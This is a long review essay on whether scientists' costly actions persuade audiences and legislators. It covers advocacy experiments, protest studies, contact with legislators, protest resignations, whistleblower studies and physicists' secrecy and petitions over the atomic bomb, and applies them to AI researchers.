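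Many scientists expect to lose credibility by taking a public position. Kotcher and colleagues (2017) tested this on a nationally representative sample of 1,235 Americans. According to Pacific Standard's *Scientists Can Also Be Advocates Without Losing Credibility*, participants read a short biography of a fictional Dr Dave Wilson, who was either a climate scientist or the chief meteorologist at a local television station. They then read one of six Facebook posts under Wilson's name, which varied in how strongly they advocated action. Eos' *Scientist Credibility Unhurt by Climate Advocacy, Study Suggests* reports almost no change in how people rated Wilson or scientists in general. The exception was a post calling for more nuclear power plants, which slightly lowered Wilson's credibility.

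Readers apparently minded a controversial policy more than advocacy itself. In a commentary quoted in *Public may be more accepting of advocacy* (2017), the scientist Simon Donner warned colleagues not to take the result as a licence to say whatever they like. If advocacy doesn't damage a scientist's standing with the public, the public has no reason to treat it as a sacrifice. Any penalty would have to come from someone else, such as an employer or colleagues.

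Advocacy may even make scientists more credible. Van Sebille, Weel and colleagues (2026), in *The effect of advocacy on perceived credibility of climate scientists*, surveyed 996 Dutch adults, who read a text by an invented professor about replacing garden tiles with plants. Some read a neutral version and others a version that urged people to act. Those who read the second version rated the professor more credible overall on a nine-item scale of competence, integrity and goodwill, and particularly credited him with caring about society, but they were no more likely to feel called to action. The advocating version also mentioned that the professor had recently removed the tiles from his own garden and built a basin for rainwater, so some of the gain may have come from his personal example.

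Attari, Krantz and Weber (2019), in *Climate change communicators’ carbon footprints affect their audience’s policy support*, isolated the effect of a researcher's personal example. They asked 3,646 Americans on Mechanical Turk to read about a talk by a leading climate researcher, who advised the audience to use less energy and recommended one of six policies, such as a carbon tax. During questions, the researcher described either a modest home with efficient appliances and green electricity that cost slightly more, or a large home with a high energy bill, no efficient appliances and no green electricity. Participants rated their support for the policy and then rated six statements about the researcher, which produced a credibility score from −1 to +1.

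The frugal researcher's credibility score averaged +0.51 and the wasteful one's averaged +0.07. For five of the six policies, support was about 0.2 points higher on a scale from 1 to 5 when the frugal researcher recommended them. For renewable energy, the most popular policy, the difference was only 0.07 points and could have been chance. The difference in credibility was 22 percent of its scale's range, compared with about 5 percent for support for most of the policies. Part of the credibility gap came from the measure itself, because one of its six statements was that the researcher's behaviour matched the advice.

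People who found the carbon-tax advocate more credible were more likely to support the tax, but this may be partly because people who dislike carbon taxes distrust anyone who proposes one. Of the 34 people who gave the advocate a credibility score below −0.5, 26 opposed the tax, and of the 81 who gave a score above +0.75, 69 supported it. The results for nuclear power suggest that people's policy views do influence their credibility ratings. Each extra point of credibility was associated with 0.94 points more support for nuclear plants. If credibility had caused all of that, the wasteful researcher's loss of about 0.44 points of credibility should have reduced support by roughly 0.4 points. The actual difference was about half as large.

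Attari and colleagues also tested whether a wasteful researcher could regain credibility. In an experiment with 1,772 people, the researcher had once flown all over the world or lived in a home that used a lot of energy, and had since changed nothing, changed somewhat or reformed completely. Partial and complete reform both restored credibility to about the level of someone with a low footprint. In the home version, partial reform meant installing efficient light bulbs and changing the thermostat setting. Complete reform meant moving to a smaller house, insulating it better and installing solar panels, which costs far more. Readers seem to have cared more about whether the researcher was a hypocrite than about how much the researcher had spent.

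This suggests a reason to resign that doesn't depend on how much a person gives up. Someone who says a laboratory's work could kill people but keeps drawing a salary for it invites the same objection as a climate scientist with a huge energy bill. Leaving removes the objection even if a better job is waiting. But it is unclear whether frugality raised trust in the main experiment or waste lowered it, because every version mentioned the researcher's habits.

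Indiana University's *IU research shows climate scientists are more credible* (2016) describes the same team's earlier surveys, which concerned advice about personal energy use. The credibility gap for home energy was a little larger in those surveys, +0.55 against 0.00. People also said they were more willing to follow a frugal researcher's advice, though saying so is easy. Stronger evidence comes from a 2018 study by Kraft-Todd and colleagues, cited by Attari and colleagues. Advocates who had installed home solar panels themselves persuaded many more people to adopt them than advocates who had not. However, a neighbour's purchase may reassure people that panels work as well as show that the neighbour is sincere.

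### Scientists who join protests

Scientists who break the law in protest risk arrest, and some argue that this makes them more persuasive. In *Actions speak louder than words*, Wyatt, Gardner and Thierry (2024), writing as members of activist groups, describe a protest in April 2022 in which scientists glued enlarged pages of scientific papers to a British government building. Police arrested nine of them, and the protest reached the front page of a national newspaper. The authors argue that visible support from scientists gives climate campaigns credibility, and that scientists who carry on calmly may suggest that the emergency isn't so bad. They concede that there is little evidence about which tactics work.

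*Out of the labs and into the streets* (Dablander, Sachisthal and Aron, 2025) reports experiments in which more than 2,800 adults, representative of the US population, read a mock newspaper article about a protest against offshore oil and gas drilling (Scimex, *Scientists protesting for the climate don't change much, study suggests*). The protest was either a legal march or an act of civil disobedience. The article either didn't mention scientists, included a scientist who endorsed the protest, or included one who took part.

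Euronews (2025) reports that support for climate policy was the same whether or not scientists were involved. Activists won more support when they marched legally than when they broke the law. Taking part did not affect the scientist's trustworthiness or the credibility of environmental science in general. *Navigating the credibility risks of environmental scientists’ activism* notes that the experiment had no version with a scientist who stayed out of activism, and that people who read the version without scientists did not rate a scientist's credibility. The experiment therefore cannot show whether activism itself helps or harms a scientist's credibility.

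The experiment does, however, compare a cheap signal with a costlier one. Endorsing a protest takes only a brief statement, whereas joining it takes at least an afternoon and possibly a night in jail. Joining did not measurably increase the scientist's credibility or support for the cause. Readers may have thought an afternoon's protest too small a sacrifice to count, which would fit Quek's results for low costs. Most Americans also have settled views on climate change, and a single article may not shift them much, whoever appears in it.

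Other evidence is more favourable to protest. *Navigating the credibility risks of environmental scientists' activism* mentions an experiment in which college students reported more personal worry about climate change after reading a mock article by a scientist engaged in activism. It also describes surveys taken immediately before and after the 2017 March for Science in the United States, between which liberals' opinions of scientists improved and conservatives' worsened. Such a split should probably concern scientists who need votes from both parties, and an average across the whole public could miss it.

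*Increase in concerns about climate change following climate strikes and civil disobedience* uses German data on protesters who were not specifically scientists. Concern about climate change rose by 0.98 percentage points after legal climate strikes and by 1.62 points after confrontational protests. The two figures are too close to rank, and the protests were not randomly assigned. But together with the American experiment, they suggest that people can dislike what protesters do and still become more worried about the issue.

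Experiments on fossil fuel divestment varied the size of a sacrifice more directly. In 2021, researchers had 1,629 Americans, 711 Indians and 575 South Africans read a mock news article about 1,000 organisations considering whether to sell their holdings in fossil fuel companies. The article varied whether the organisations sold, how diverse they were, and whether analysts expected the sale to cut their investment earnings significantly. News of divestment did not significantly raise support for climate policies in any of the three countries, and a higher financial cost made no significant difference. Inattention probably doesn't explain these results, since people who read that the organisations had divested generally came to think that divestment was becoming more common. The findings may not apply to individual scientists, however, because a university's lower returns may seem less of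 a sacrifice than a researcher's lost job.

### What free statements reveal

Whether audiences can learn anything from a statement that requires no sacrifice depends partly on who makes it. In *Virtue Signals*, Angeli and Lowe (2022) examined tweets about racial justice by American academics, 62 percent of whom had posted at least one in support. They then emailed 11,450 academics, posing as students who wanted to meet about graduate study. Half of the emails used distinctively Black names and half used distinctively white ones. Academics who had never tweeted in support of racial justice were 5.3 percentage points less likely to accept a meeting with a Black student than with a white one, while those who had were 1.9 points more likely to.

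Much of the difference remained when Angeli and Lowe compared academics who were similar in rank, politics, department and other traits. Tweeting was also associated with other behaviour that took some effort. For example, academics who had tweeted had 41 percent more Black co-authors. In a separate study of 1,704 American Twitter users, people who chose to retweet a message from the NAACP, a civil rights organisation, gave it 53 percent more out of a $5 payment than people who didn't. The donations were private, so they are hard to attribute to a wish for approval.

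In the weeks after a police officer murdered George Floyd, a Black man, in Minneapolis on 25 May 2020, academics were under strong pressure to speak out. Tweets from those weeks did not help predict how academics treated Black students once Angeli and Lowe accounted for tweets from several months later, which remained highly informative. Tweeting took little effort in either period, but academics had more to gain from tweeting, or more to lose by staying quiet, in the first.

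An open letter could lose its value in the same way. A signature probably reveals more about the signer's views when few colleagues have signed and managers are indifferent than when half the office has signed and people are asking about those who haven't. For the July 2026 letter on slowing AI development, it would help to know which employees signed before their chief executives did.

Angeli and Lowe's results also suggest that a costlier statement is not necessarily a better signal. Writing a tweet takes more effort than retweeting, but when both were in the same analysis, only retweets predicted how academics treated the students. The likely explanation is that an original tweet brings its author more attention and credit, which can outweigh the extra effort. Privately stated support for the NAACP's work also seemed to predict donations somewhat better than a public retweet did, but the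 difference could easily be due to chance.

Audiences don't always recognise what easily made statements reveal. When Angeli and Lowe asked 1,752 graduate students to predict the results of the email experiment, the average guess was fairly accurate, but about half of the students thought the tweets were almost uninformative. This cynicism is partly useful, because people have less reason to fake a statement that nobody will believe. Statements also don't always match conduct. Angeli and Lowe cite a 2005 study by Pager and Quillian in which 156 employers' stated willingness to hire former offenders did not predict whom they hired.

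Endorsements can also persuade when they require no sacrifice from the endorser. *Mobilizing action*, published by Boston College, describes four experiments that researchers at Boston College and Princeton ran with roughly 55,000 people in all. In two, Americans chose between policies or products that differed in who supported or opposed them: scientists, ordinary citizens, government bodies or private companies. The topics included climate policy, vaccines and AI policy. A third let people give part of a bonus to a data-privacy charity, and the fourth tested Facebook advertisements for energy-saving appliances.

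People responded most when scientists and ordinary citizens backed the same solution, even when government and companies opposed it. Boston College reports the direction of these effects but not their size, so we can't tell whether a joint endorsement does more than, for instance, a researcher setting an example by living frugally. But the endorsers gave up nothing, and some people who heard about them gave away real money. For scientists who want AI rules that companies resist, evidence of public agreement might be more useful than another resignation, though the experiments did not compare the two.

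### From opinion to policy

None of these experiments features an AI researcher who resigns or gives up money. A simple test would give all participants the same warning from the same researcher, but vary whether the researcher still works at the laboratory, has left for an equally good job, or has made the same move but forfeited $2 million of shares. Comparing the first two versions would show the effect of leaving, including any benefit from no longer seeming hypocritical, and comparing the last two would show the effect of the money. Participants would need to rate both the danger and the researcher's sincerity.

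Such an experiment would also have to be large. Attari and colleagues had about 300 readers for each version of each policy, just enough to reliably detect an effect of 0.2 points on their five-point scale. Detecting an effect half that size would take about 1,200 readers per version. A smaller experiment that found no effect would be hard to interpret, since an effect too small for it to detect could still matter in a close vote.

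Even a well-designed test would measure only what people think or say they support, or at most what they give to a charity. None of the experiments above tracked whether opinions led to a law or a company rule. Attari and colleagues say they do not know how support in a survey translates into political action. They cite Levine and Kline's 2017 study, which found that legislators are on average far more responsive to organised activists than to public opinion. A resignation that barely changed public opinion could still affect policy if it brought new members and donors to a group that lobbies for rules.

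## Statistical studies of protest, resignation and whistleblowing

Legislative votes are a more concrete measure of influence than survey answers. *Revealing Issue Salience via Costly Protest* (Gause 2020) compares votes in the US House of Representatives with protests in members' districts, to see whether members do more for people who find it harder to protest. Gause used protests about civil rights, minority issues and civil liberties that the New York Times reported between 1991 and 1995. She and her assistants looked for House bills on the same issues in the same congressional session, and recorded whether the district's member voted the way the protesters wanted. Gause treated protests by Black, Latino and Asian American groups as costlier than those by white groups, partly because police treat protesters from these minority groups more harshly. She also treated protests by poor people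 as costlier than those by affluent people.

Gause gives the main estimates in *Black people have protested police killings for years* (Good Authority, 2020). Legislators were 44 percent more likely to vote for Black protesters' demands than for white protesters' demands, and 39 percent more likely to vote for Latino protesters' demands. They were 32 percent more likely to side with low-income protesters than with affluent ones. If these figures compare probabilities, a 44 percent increase would raise a 30 percent chance of support to about 43 percent. The gaps remained when Gause compared protests of equal size, disruptiveness and media coverage. In *The Limits of Costly Protest* (Gause, 2022), a chapter of her later book, she found that a legislator's party, race and electoral safety changed the size of the effect but rarely its direction.

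Gause did not measure what these protesters risked or lost, but used race and income as proxies. Both are related to many other things that could affect how legislators respond. For example, a white group protesting over civil liberties may have wanted something quite different from what a Black group wanted, and legislators may have responded to the demand rather than the risk. Gause controlled for public opinion, party and legislators' own preferences, but these controls are only as good as the measurements behind them. The New York Times's choice of which protests to cover could also affect the results. If protests by poor people had to be more impressive than those by affluent people to be covered, the poor people's protests in the data would be unusually persuasive.

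A vote for a bill also does not guarantee a binding rule. In *Political Scientist LaGina Gause Probes the Power of Protest*, Gause told Schmidt that police unions and institutional rules hindered legislators who tried to change policing after the murder of George Floyd.

One of her comparisons is closer to the choice between signing a letter and resigning, because it concerns what protesters did rather than who they were. Legislators were 10 percent more likely to support the demands of people who marched or rallied than of people who signed online petitions or posted on social media. This figure probably comes from a second dataset, of protests in 2012, which Gause collected to study the internet's influence. It is by far the smallest of the four differences, so most of the apparent advantage of costly protest in her work depends on who was protesting.

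Gause argues in *The Advantage of Disadvantage* that people with few resources can protest only when they care intensely about an issue, while people with plenty can protest even when they don't. By this argument, a tenured professor who joins a Saturday march reveals little about how much they care. A junior researcher on a one-year contract reveals more, but a legislator who sees both in the same crowd is unlikely to know which is which.

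The theory also relies on elections. Members of Congress respond to costly protest because people who will risk arrest over an issue will probably also vote on it. Scientists seldom have enough votes in a district to pose that threat. A House district has roughly 760,000 residents, so even if all of the about 1,200 signers of the July 2026 letter on slowing AI had lived in one district, they would have been a tiny share of its voters. Most members had few or no signers as constituents. Scientists can offer knowledge of the danger, as the informative protesters do in Lohmann's model, but Gause's results are about how strongly people want something.

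### Letters, calls and visits

Randomised experiments on contact with legislators are better evidence of cause, and the political scientist Daniel Bergan worked on two. In New Hampshire, constituents emailed state legislators in support of smoke-free workplace bills. MSUToday (2023) quotes Bergan's estimate that the emails raised support on critical votes by 20 percentage points. In Michigan, Bergan and Richard Cole arranged for constituents to telephone randomly chosen legislators about a bill. Support rose by 11 to 12 points, and *Constituent contacts can influence how legislators vote* (Bergan, 2015) reports that the effect did not depend on a legislator's party or gender or on how competitive the district was.

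*Writing Your Representatives* compares the two experiments and reports that legislators in New Hampshire received only about three emails each. Those in Michigan received 22, 33 or 65 calls. The group that received 65 calls responded slightly less than the others, but the experiment was too small to distinguish the effects of the three call volumes. A phone call takes more effort than an email, so a simple theory of costly signals would predict a larger effect in Michigan. However, the experiments also differed in state, bill and year. New Hampshire's House has 400 members with a few thousand constituents each, so three emails may have been unusual enough for a legislator to notice.

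In *Can learning constituency opinion affect how legislators vote?*, Butler and Nickerson tested a signal that required even less of constituents. They surveyed 10,690 people in New Mexico about the governor's spending proposals for a special session in the summer of 2008. Respondents gave up only a few minutes and did not ask anyone for anything. Butler and Nickerson then gave a randomly selected half of the legislature the results for their own districts, and those legislators were much more likely to vote in line with local opinion.

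Cheap messages to legislators may lose their effect once everyone sends them. Cluverius (2017), in *How the Flattened Costs of Grassroots Lobbying Affect Legislator Responsiveness*, argues that the volume of messages used to show how much an issue mattered to constituents because producing many of them was expensive. Software has removed most of that expense. The Public Affairs Council's summary of his work, *High-Volume Messaging ‘No Longer Works’*, reports that volume had no effect on how legislators responded and may even put them off.

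Congressional staff also say they prefer contact that takes effort. In a survey by the Congressional Management Foundation, which works with congressional offices, senior staff gave most weight to visits from constituents, then to individually written messages, and least to form messages. But staff may not behave quite as they say. The Monkey Cage's *How Constituent Contact Matters in the U.S. Congress* (2013) describes research in which frequent contact, whether by letter, email, call or visit, most consistently predicted which constituents a legislator thought of as affected by an issue.

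None of this research separates the effect of effort from the effect of content. An original message takes a constituent more time to write, but it also tells the office something it didn't know, such as how a rule would affect a particular hospital. A visit takes effort too, but it also lets the constituent answer questions. To separate the two effects, an experiment would have to deliver the same words with more or less visible effort, and none of these experiments did. Still, the results give some reason to think that fifty scientists could achieve more by each writing to their own representative about their own work than by signing a joint letter.

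### Officials who resigned in protest

Edward Weisband and Thomas Franck's 1975 book *Resignation in Protest* is the best-known attempt to count protest resignations. They studied senior American officials who resigned in the twentieth century, with or without protest. They counted an official as a protester if he publicly criticised the government between six months before leaving and two years after, in terms that were "reasonably loud, clear, and, above all, attributable". Shapiro (1976), in *Book Review*, reports their figures, including a comparison with British ministers.

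| | United States | Britain |
|---|---|---|
| Resigners who protested publicly | 8.7% | 53.8% |
| Protesters who later regained an equal or higher post | 3% | 45.2% |
| Quiet resigners who later did so | 20% | 41.7% |

Only 11.8 percent of the Americans who resigned in protest returned to government in any post, compared with 35.8 percent of those who left quietly. The protesters' percentages would fit a group of just 34, of whom four returned and one regained his former rank. If the 34 had returned at the same rate as the quiet resigners, about twelve would have come back. *Muslim Ban or Otherwise* (Davis 2017) quotes the book's conclusion that people who showed such independence would probably be ostracized.

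Shapiro doubted that one could conclude much from the statistics. A protester might have stayed out of government because his party lost power, or because he no longer wanted to serve. A quiet resigner might have objected strongly and pursued the objection in another way. Thomas Jefferson would count as a quiet resigner under the book's definition, because he left George Washington's cabinet in 1793 without publicly attacking the president, but he helped found the first opposition party and later led it to power.

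Weisband and Franck valued protest resignations whether or not they changed a policy, and the statistics Shapiro reports all concern careers. The evidence on policy comes from individual cases. In October 1973 President Richard Nixon ordered the attorney general, Elliot Richardson, to fire Archibald Cox, the special prosecutor investigating the Watergate scandal. Richardson and his deputy, William Ruckelshaus, resigned. Shapiro credits them with helping to force Nixon to hand over the White House tapes and with giving the first push to the House's impeachment investigation. But Robert Bork, the next official in line, opposed the firing, yet carried it out and stayed. He kept the prosecution team running and appointed Cox's successor, which Shapiro considers important to the eventual result.

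Richardson had also promised a Senate committee that he would not fire Cox without cause. Staying would have meant breaking that public promise, so his resignation is weaker evidence of what he thought about the investigation than it first appears. In the week before he resigned, he had taken part in attempts to make Cox accept limits on the investigation.

A British minister who resigned in protest was about as likely to return to high office as one who left quietly, so on average protesting did little to hurt a minister's career. Weisband and Franck nevertheless thought that such resignations worked better in Britain than in America, which is a problem for the view that a resignation gets its force from the sacrifice involved. Ministers who resigned kept their seats in Parliament, where they could go on attacking the policy, and Shapiro adds that the opposition needed them because it had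 few other sources of inside information. If that is right, a platform and a ready ally mattered more than a sacrifice. A scientist who leaves a laboratory has no seat in Parliament, though a university post or a research institute may partly replace one.

More recent counts are larger, but they also don't record which policies changed. Clark (2021), in *Should We Stay or Should We Go*, found more than a hundred officials who resigned on principle during Donald Trump's first term. Of these, 55 had worked full time and 87 part time, mostly on advisory boards, which they could presumably leave without losing much income. *Public servants with nearly 450 years of experience have resigned in protest*, by the watchdog group CREW, lists another 72 from the early part of the second term. They include 21 technology specialists who left the US DOGE Service together, saying that they would not use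 their skills to compromise government systems. CREW calls this level of protest unprecedented as far as anyone knows, but Clark could find no list for earlier administrations to compare with hers.

Clark thinks joint action is strongest when powerful officials threaten to resign together before the decision is final. Completed resignations could leave a group weaker. Six of the twenty members of a presidential council on HIV and AIDS resigned in June 2017, and six months later Trump dismissed everyone who remained. A threat from one person can be enough if that person is hard to replace. When the Reagan administration planned lie-detector tests for officials with access to highly classified information, the secretary of state, George Shultz, told reporters that he would leave the day he learned he was not trusted. According to a Brown University account, the White House quickly backed down.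 Shultz kept his job and gave up nothing, so the episode fits leverage better than signalling.

People who stay may still disagree with their employer. In the formal model in *Quitting in protest*, moderate civil servants are the most likely to leave when a president imposes policies they dislike. Some with more extreme views stay and wait for the next president. If laboratories work similarly, the researchers most opposed to a company's plans could be among those who stay.

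### Whistleblowers and what they knew

Beri and Baker (2026), in *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies*, collected much more detail on fewer people. They drew 30 cases at random from lists of notable whistleblowers kept by Wikipedia and the Government Accountability Project, an American charity. The cases dated from 1978 to 2020 and spanned 15 industries. Beri and Baker spent 1.5 to 3 hours on each case, using interviews and news reports to fill in 58 fields. Where the sources were unclear about a fact, they gave a range that allows for either answer.

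Of the 30 whistleblowers, at least 87 percent seemed to have moral motives, often mixed with others. At least a third had a grudge, and 27 percent had some financial motive. Employers or others retaliated against 57 to 67 percent, most commonly through harassment or unjust dismissal. Careers suffered in 43 to 57 percent of cases and benefited in 17 to 30 percent. Half of the whistleblowers first went to somebody inside the organisation, but at least 83 percent eventually went outside it. Only four sought anonymity, and two of them later lost it.

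Beri and Baker say that they selected only whistleblowers who had succeeded, most of them famous, so their 30 cases can't show whether people who suffer retaliation are more likely to succeed. That also depends on how often whistleblowers who failed suffered retaliation. Suppose that 1,000 people blew the whistle, 100 succeeded, and 60 of those 100 suffered retaliation, which is close to the rate in the data. If 30 percent of the 900 who failed also suffered it, the success rate was 18 percent among people who met retaliation and 6 percent among the rest. If 90 percent of those who failed suffered it, the success rate was 7 percent among people who met retaliation and 31 percent among the rest.

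Success may also cause retaliation, since retaliation comes after the disclosure and a company has more reason to punish someone whose disclosure is doing damage. Lists of notable cases may overrepresent whistleblowers who were punished, even among those who succeeded, because retaliation makes a better news story.

Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2009), in *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?*, avoided part of this problem by starting with frauds instead of whistleblowers. They began with 2,171 shareholder lawsuits filed in the United States from 1996 to 2004, kept those against large domestic companies, and removed suits that looked frivolous, which left 216 alleged frauds. They read about 800 news articles per case to find out who first exposed each one. Employees exposed 17 percent, the media 13 percent, and regulators from outside finance another 13 percent. The Securities and Exchange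 Commission, whose job includes policing such fraud, exposed 7 percent.

Dyck and colleagues attribute much of the pattern in who detects fraud to access to information. Employees and industry regulators come across evidence in their ordinary work, while an outside lawyer has to search for it. Access to inside information raised the probability that a given type of actor would detect a fraud by 15 percentage points. When the researchers gave more weight to frauds with larger fines and settlements, the advantage of having access was no longer distinguishable from zero, and the media's share of detections rose to 24 percent. They attribute this to outsiders' willingness to bear the expense of investigating when the stakes are high enough.

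Among the employees who exposed a fraud, 45 percent did not identify themselves individually, so they set off a scandal without a visible sacrifice that could have persuaded anyone. Their share is more than three times the rate of anonymity among Beri and Baker's famous cases, which suggests that lists of well-known whistleblowers can greatly understate how common anonymity is. Of the employees who gave their names, 82 percent said that as a result they had lost their jobs, quit under pressure or seen their duties change significantly.

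Evidence on financial rewards supports the same conclusion. A US law gives people who expose fraud against the government 15 to 30 percent of the money recovered, and the successful claimants in this sample collected an average of $46.7 million. Such rewards are most likely in healthcare, where the government pays many of the bills. Employees exposed 41 percent of healthcare frauds, compared with 14 percent in other industries. Someone might make an accusation for that much money regardless of what they believed, but investigators can check invoices. Laws that protect AI whistleblowers may likewise lead more people to come forward while making each disclosure a weaker signal of belief, which is worthwhile if the disclosures can be verified.

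These findings apply best to dissenters who bring documents or test results. Accounting fraud leaves records, but a forecast that a future AI system will escape human control has no such records to support it, so audiences may have to rely more on what they think of the forecaster. Dyck and colleagues also studied frauds that somebody eventually exposed, so they can't say how many employees raised an alarm about a fraud that stayed hidden.

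### What a proper test would need

Researchers would have to draw up the list of cases before looking at the outcomes. Clark's method is a fair model for resignations, because she started with lists of everyone who had left the administration and then searched for signs of protest. For AI, a researcher could start with everyone who left the safety teams of the main laboratories in a given period, along with every open letter on the subject, including those that got few signatures and no press coverage. Failed acts would be the hardest to find, because newspapers won't have reported most of them. They would include complaints that regulators never acted on, threats to resign that managers ignored, and resignations by people who told only their friends that they were leaving over safety. Finding them would take interviews and archival research.

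For each act, the researcher would need to know what the person expected to lose at the time of the decision, which depends on such things as which shares had vested and what other job offers they had. It would be best to ask early, because people may remember the risk differently depending on whether their protest succeeded. Other people, who don't know what the dissenter gave up, should then score the policy effect after a fixed period. Dyck and colleagues took similar care to identify who had exposed each fraud. They had at least two people code every case independently, and a year later they coded every case again themselves without consulting the first results. They concluded that the Texas edition of the Wall Street Journal exposed Enron. A less careful count would have credited Sherron Watkins, the employee whom the press called the Enron whistleblower.

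The small number of resignations is a serious obstacle. If 5 percent of letters and 15 percent of resignations led to a binding rule, a study would need about 140 of each to have a good chance of detecting the difference. Few technologies have produced 140 public resignations. Pooling several technologies would enlarge the sample but also mix cases in which governments were ready to act with cases in which they were not.

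A field experiment could avoid some of these problems. A scientist who had given up shares could send the same warning to many legislators, mentioning the shares only to a randomly chosen half. The researchers would then compare how many in each half asked for a meeting or voted for a relevant bill. To detect a difference of 12 points, about the size of the effect of the Michigan calls, they would need about 540 legislators, slightly more than there are in Congress. The effect of mentioning the shares would presumably be smaller, because the Michigan figure compares contact with no contact, while this experiment would only add a sentence to the warning. Detecting a 6-point difference would take more than 2,000 legislators, so the experiment would have to include many state legislatures. It would also not measure the effect on presidents, ministers or company boards, who have often made the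 most important decisions. For them, the better evidence comes from single cases in which officials recorded their reasons, and decisions about the atomic bomb left many such records.

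## Physicists and the atomic bomb, 1939 to 1954

In January 1939 physicists learned that a uranium nucleus struck by a neutron can split in two, a process called fission. If each split released enough neutrons to split other nuclei, the resulting chain reaction could drive a power station or a bomb. Over the next fifteen years some physicists withheld papers, wrote secret reports, signed petitions and lobbied Congress to influence what governments did with fission, and one left the American bomb project on moral grounds. Letters and memoranda from the period often show whether their objections reached the people in charge.

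### Keeping fission out of the journals

Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist who had fled Nazi Germany, thought of the chain reaction in 1933 and feared from the start that it would lead to bombs. Weart's *Scientists with a secret* describes how Szilard patented the idea and persuaded the British government to keep the patent secret. British physicists suspected that he wanted money. The patent was a poor signal of concern, because someone hoping to get rich would also have taken one out.

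In February 1939 Szilard, who was by then in New York without a job, wrote to Frédéric Joliot, who led a research group in Paris. He said that physicists might need to stop publishing on fission, and that he would cable if they agreed on anything. Two days later Enrico Fermi, the leading nuclear physicist at Columbia University, wrote to Joliot about his own fission work and did not mention secrecy. No cable came in the following weeks, and in March Joliot's group published its discovery that fission releases neutrons.

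The Columbia physicists had found the same thing and had sent their papers to the *Physical Review* the day after German troops invaded what was left of Czechoslovakia. Szilard and Edward Teller, another Hungarian refugee, now argued for holding the papers back. Fermi hated the idea but went along with the majority and asked the journal to wait. Two leading British physicists and a group working on fission in Washington promised their support. Niels Bohr agreed to cooperate, although he doubted that fission could produce a devastating explosion or that anyone could keep important results secret.

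These physicists mainly risked losing credit for their discoveries if they withheld their results. Szilard's plan reduced that risk. Physicists would submit papers as usual to establish the date, journals would delay printing them, and cooperating laboratories would exchange manuscripts. Because physicists then had less to lose by not publishing, their silence was weaker evidence of alarm, but Szilard needed everyone to take part more than he needed proof of their sincerity.

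Joliot refused in April. He believed in open science, thought nuclear power was much closer than a bomb, and needed to publish first to raise money for his research. His group also doubted that every laboratory would keep to the agreement, and an inaccurate American news release had led them to believe that the key result was already public. They knew that Columbia had put its own priority at risk by delaying its papers, but this did not persuade them. Weart thinks they might have found the plan more plausible if Fermi, Bohr or a leading American had written to them, because as far as they knew only two refugees on the fringes of the Columbia group were behind it. *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes*, Smyth's official account for the US government, makes the episode look much simpler by attributing Joliot's refusal to the publication of a single letter and counting Fermi among those who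 initiated the restraint.

The Columbia group then published too. A second French paper, which estimated that each fission released three or four neutrons, led scientists in Britain and Germany to alert their governments to the possibilities of uranium.

Szilard kept trying, and in February 1940 he withheld his own paper on how to build a reactor. He later persuaded a graduate student to hold back a doctoral thesis. He also asked a government committee to supplement the salaries of young physicists who gave up publications, since they had not yet established their reputations. The committee did nothing, and an admiral at one of its meetings suggested that the scientists censor themselves.

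American physicists began restricting publication of fission research within weeks of a June 1940 paper from Berkeley that described the first step towards making plutonium. Gregory Breit, a physicist who had discussed secrecy at length with Szilard, used his position on a National Research Council committee to ask journal editors to send him fission papers before publication. His committee would circulate sensitive papers privately and hoped eventually to publish them with their original dates and an acknowledgement of the authors' public spirit. The editors agreed, and the system soon covered all American fission research without any government involvement.

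Breit's system was a stated commitment with no legal force, but it may have mattered a great deal. Fermi had measured how few neutrons carbon absorbs, and a senior colleague at Columbia persuaded him not to publish the figure. German scientists later got the figure wrong, gave up on carbon for their reactors and turned to heavy water, which was scarce.

The war is the main alternative explanation for why the physicists changed their minds. Ernest Lawrence, who ran the Berkeley laboratory, told Breit that he would have opposed such a scheme six months earlier but now felt that the country was practically at war. Still, because Szilard had persisted, Breit already had a plan to adapt when the German army reached France.

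### The Franck Report and the Szilard petition

By 1 June 1945 the United States was close to having a bomb, and Germany, which many of the project's scientists had feared, had surrendered. That day the Interim Committee, which advised the government on atomic policy, recommended using the bomb against Japan as soon as possible and without warning. Arthur Compton, who directed the project's Chicago laboratory, told his staff, and seven of them formed a committee, chaired by the physicist James Franck, to reply.

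In *The Franck Report*, Franck, Hughes and colleagues (1945) argued mainly from American self-interest. Other countries could build bombs within ten years, and the United States would be at a disadvantage in an arms race because its people and industry were crowded into a few cities. A surprise attack on Japan would also destroy the trust needed for an agreement on international control. They proposed first demonstrating the bomb to representatives of the United Nations in a desert or on a barren island. They did not rule out using it on Japan afterwards, if the United Nations and American public opinion approved.

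Franck took the report to Washington on 12 June to give to Henry Stimson, the secretary of war. According to the Nuclear Museum's *The Franck Report* (2017), an aide falsely told him that Stimson was out of town, so he left it with an assistant. Compton had attached a note criticising it for leaving out the lives that using the bomb might save. Stimson may never have seen the report.

The proposal for a demonstration did reach the Interim Committee through its scientific panel, whose members were Compton, Fermi, Lawrence and J. Robert Oppenheimer, the director of the Los Alamos laboratory. On 16 June the panel reported that some colleagues wanted a purely technical demonstration, but that it could propose none likely to end the war. The panel also recommended telling Russia, France and China about the weapon before using it (*Science Panel's Report to the Interim Committee*, 1945). In July,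 President Harry Truman told Stalin only that the United States had an unusually destructive new weapon. The panel's members had the best access of any scientists and supported using the bomb, yet the government followed little of their advice on diplomacy.

Szilard then tried a petition. In a cover letter to an early version, he pointed out that people condemned Germans for not protesting Nazi crimes, and argued that American scientists would have less excuse for silence. The final text, *A Petition to the President of the United States*, dated 17 July, asked Truman not to use atomic bombs unless he had made the surrender terms public in detail and Japan had refused them. It also asked him to weigh the moral responsibilities even if Japan refused.

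Accounts differ on how many people signed Szilard's petition. In *The July 1945 Szilard Petition on the Atomic Bomb*, Gest examined the originals in the National Archives and found about 152 names on three versions. At least 67 were from Oak Ridge, Tennessee, where Gest himself had signed. The Oak Ridge version, unlike Szilard's, asked for a demonstration of the bomb. Few if any signatures came from Los Alamos, because Oppenheimer had talked Teller out of circulating the petition there.

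Szilard handed the petition to Compton on 19 July, and it passed through two Army officers before reaching Stimson's office on 1 August, five days before the attack on Hiroshima. The order to drop the bomb had gone out on 25 July. Stimson's assistant put the petition in a secret file. An Army captain wrote in a May 1946 memorandum that the petition was not forwarded because the proper authorities had already settled the question, the scientists had been free to express their views through the panel, and the president was abroad.

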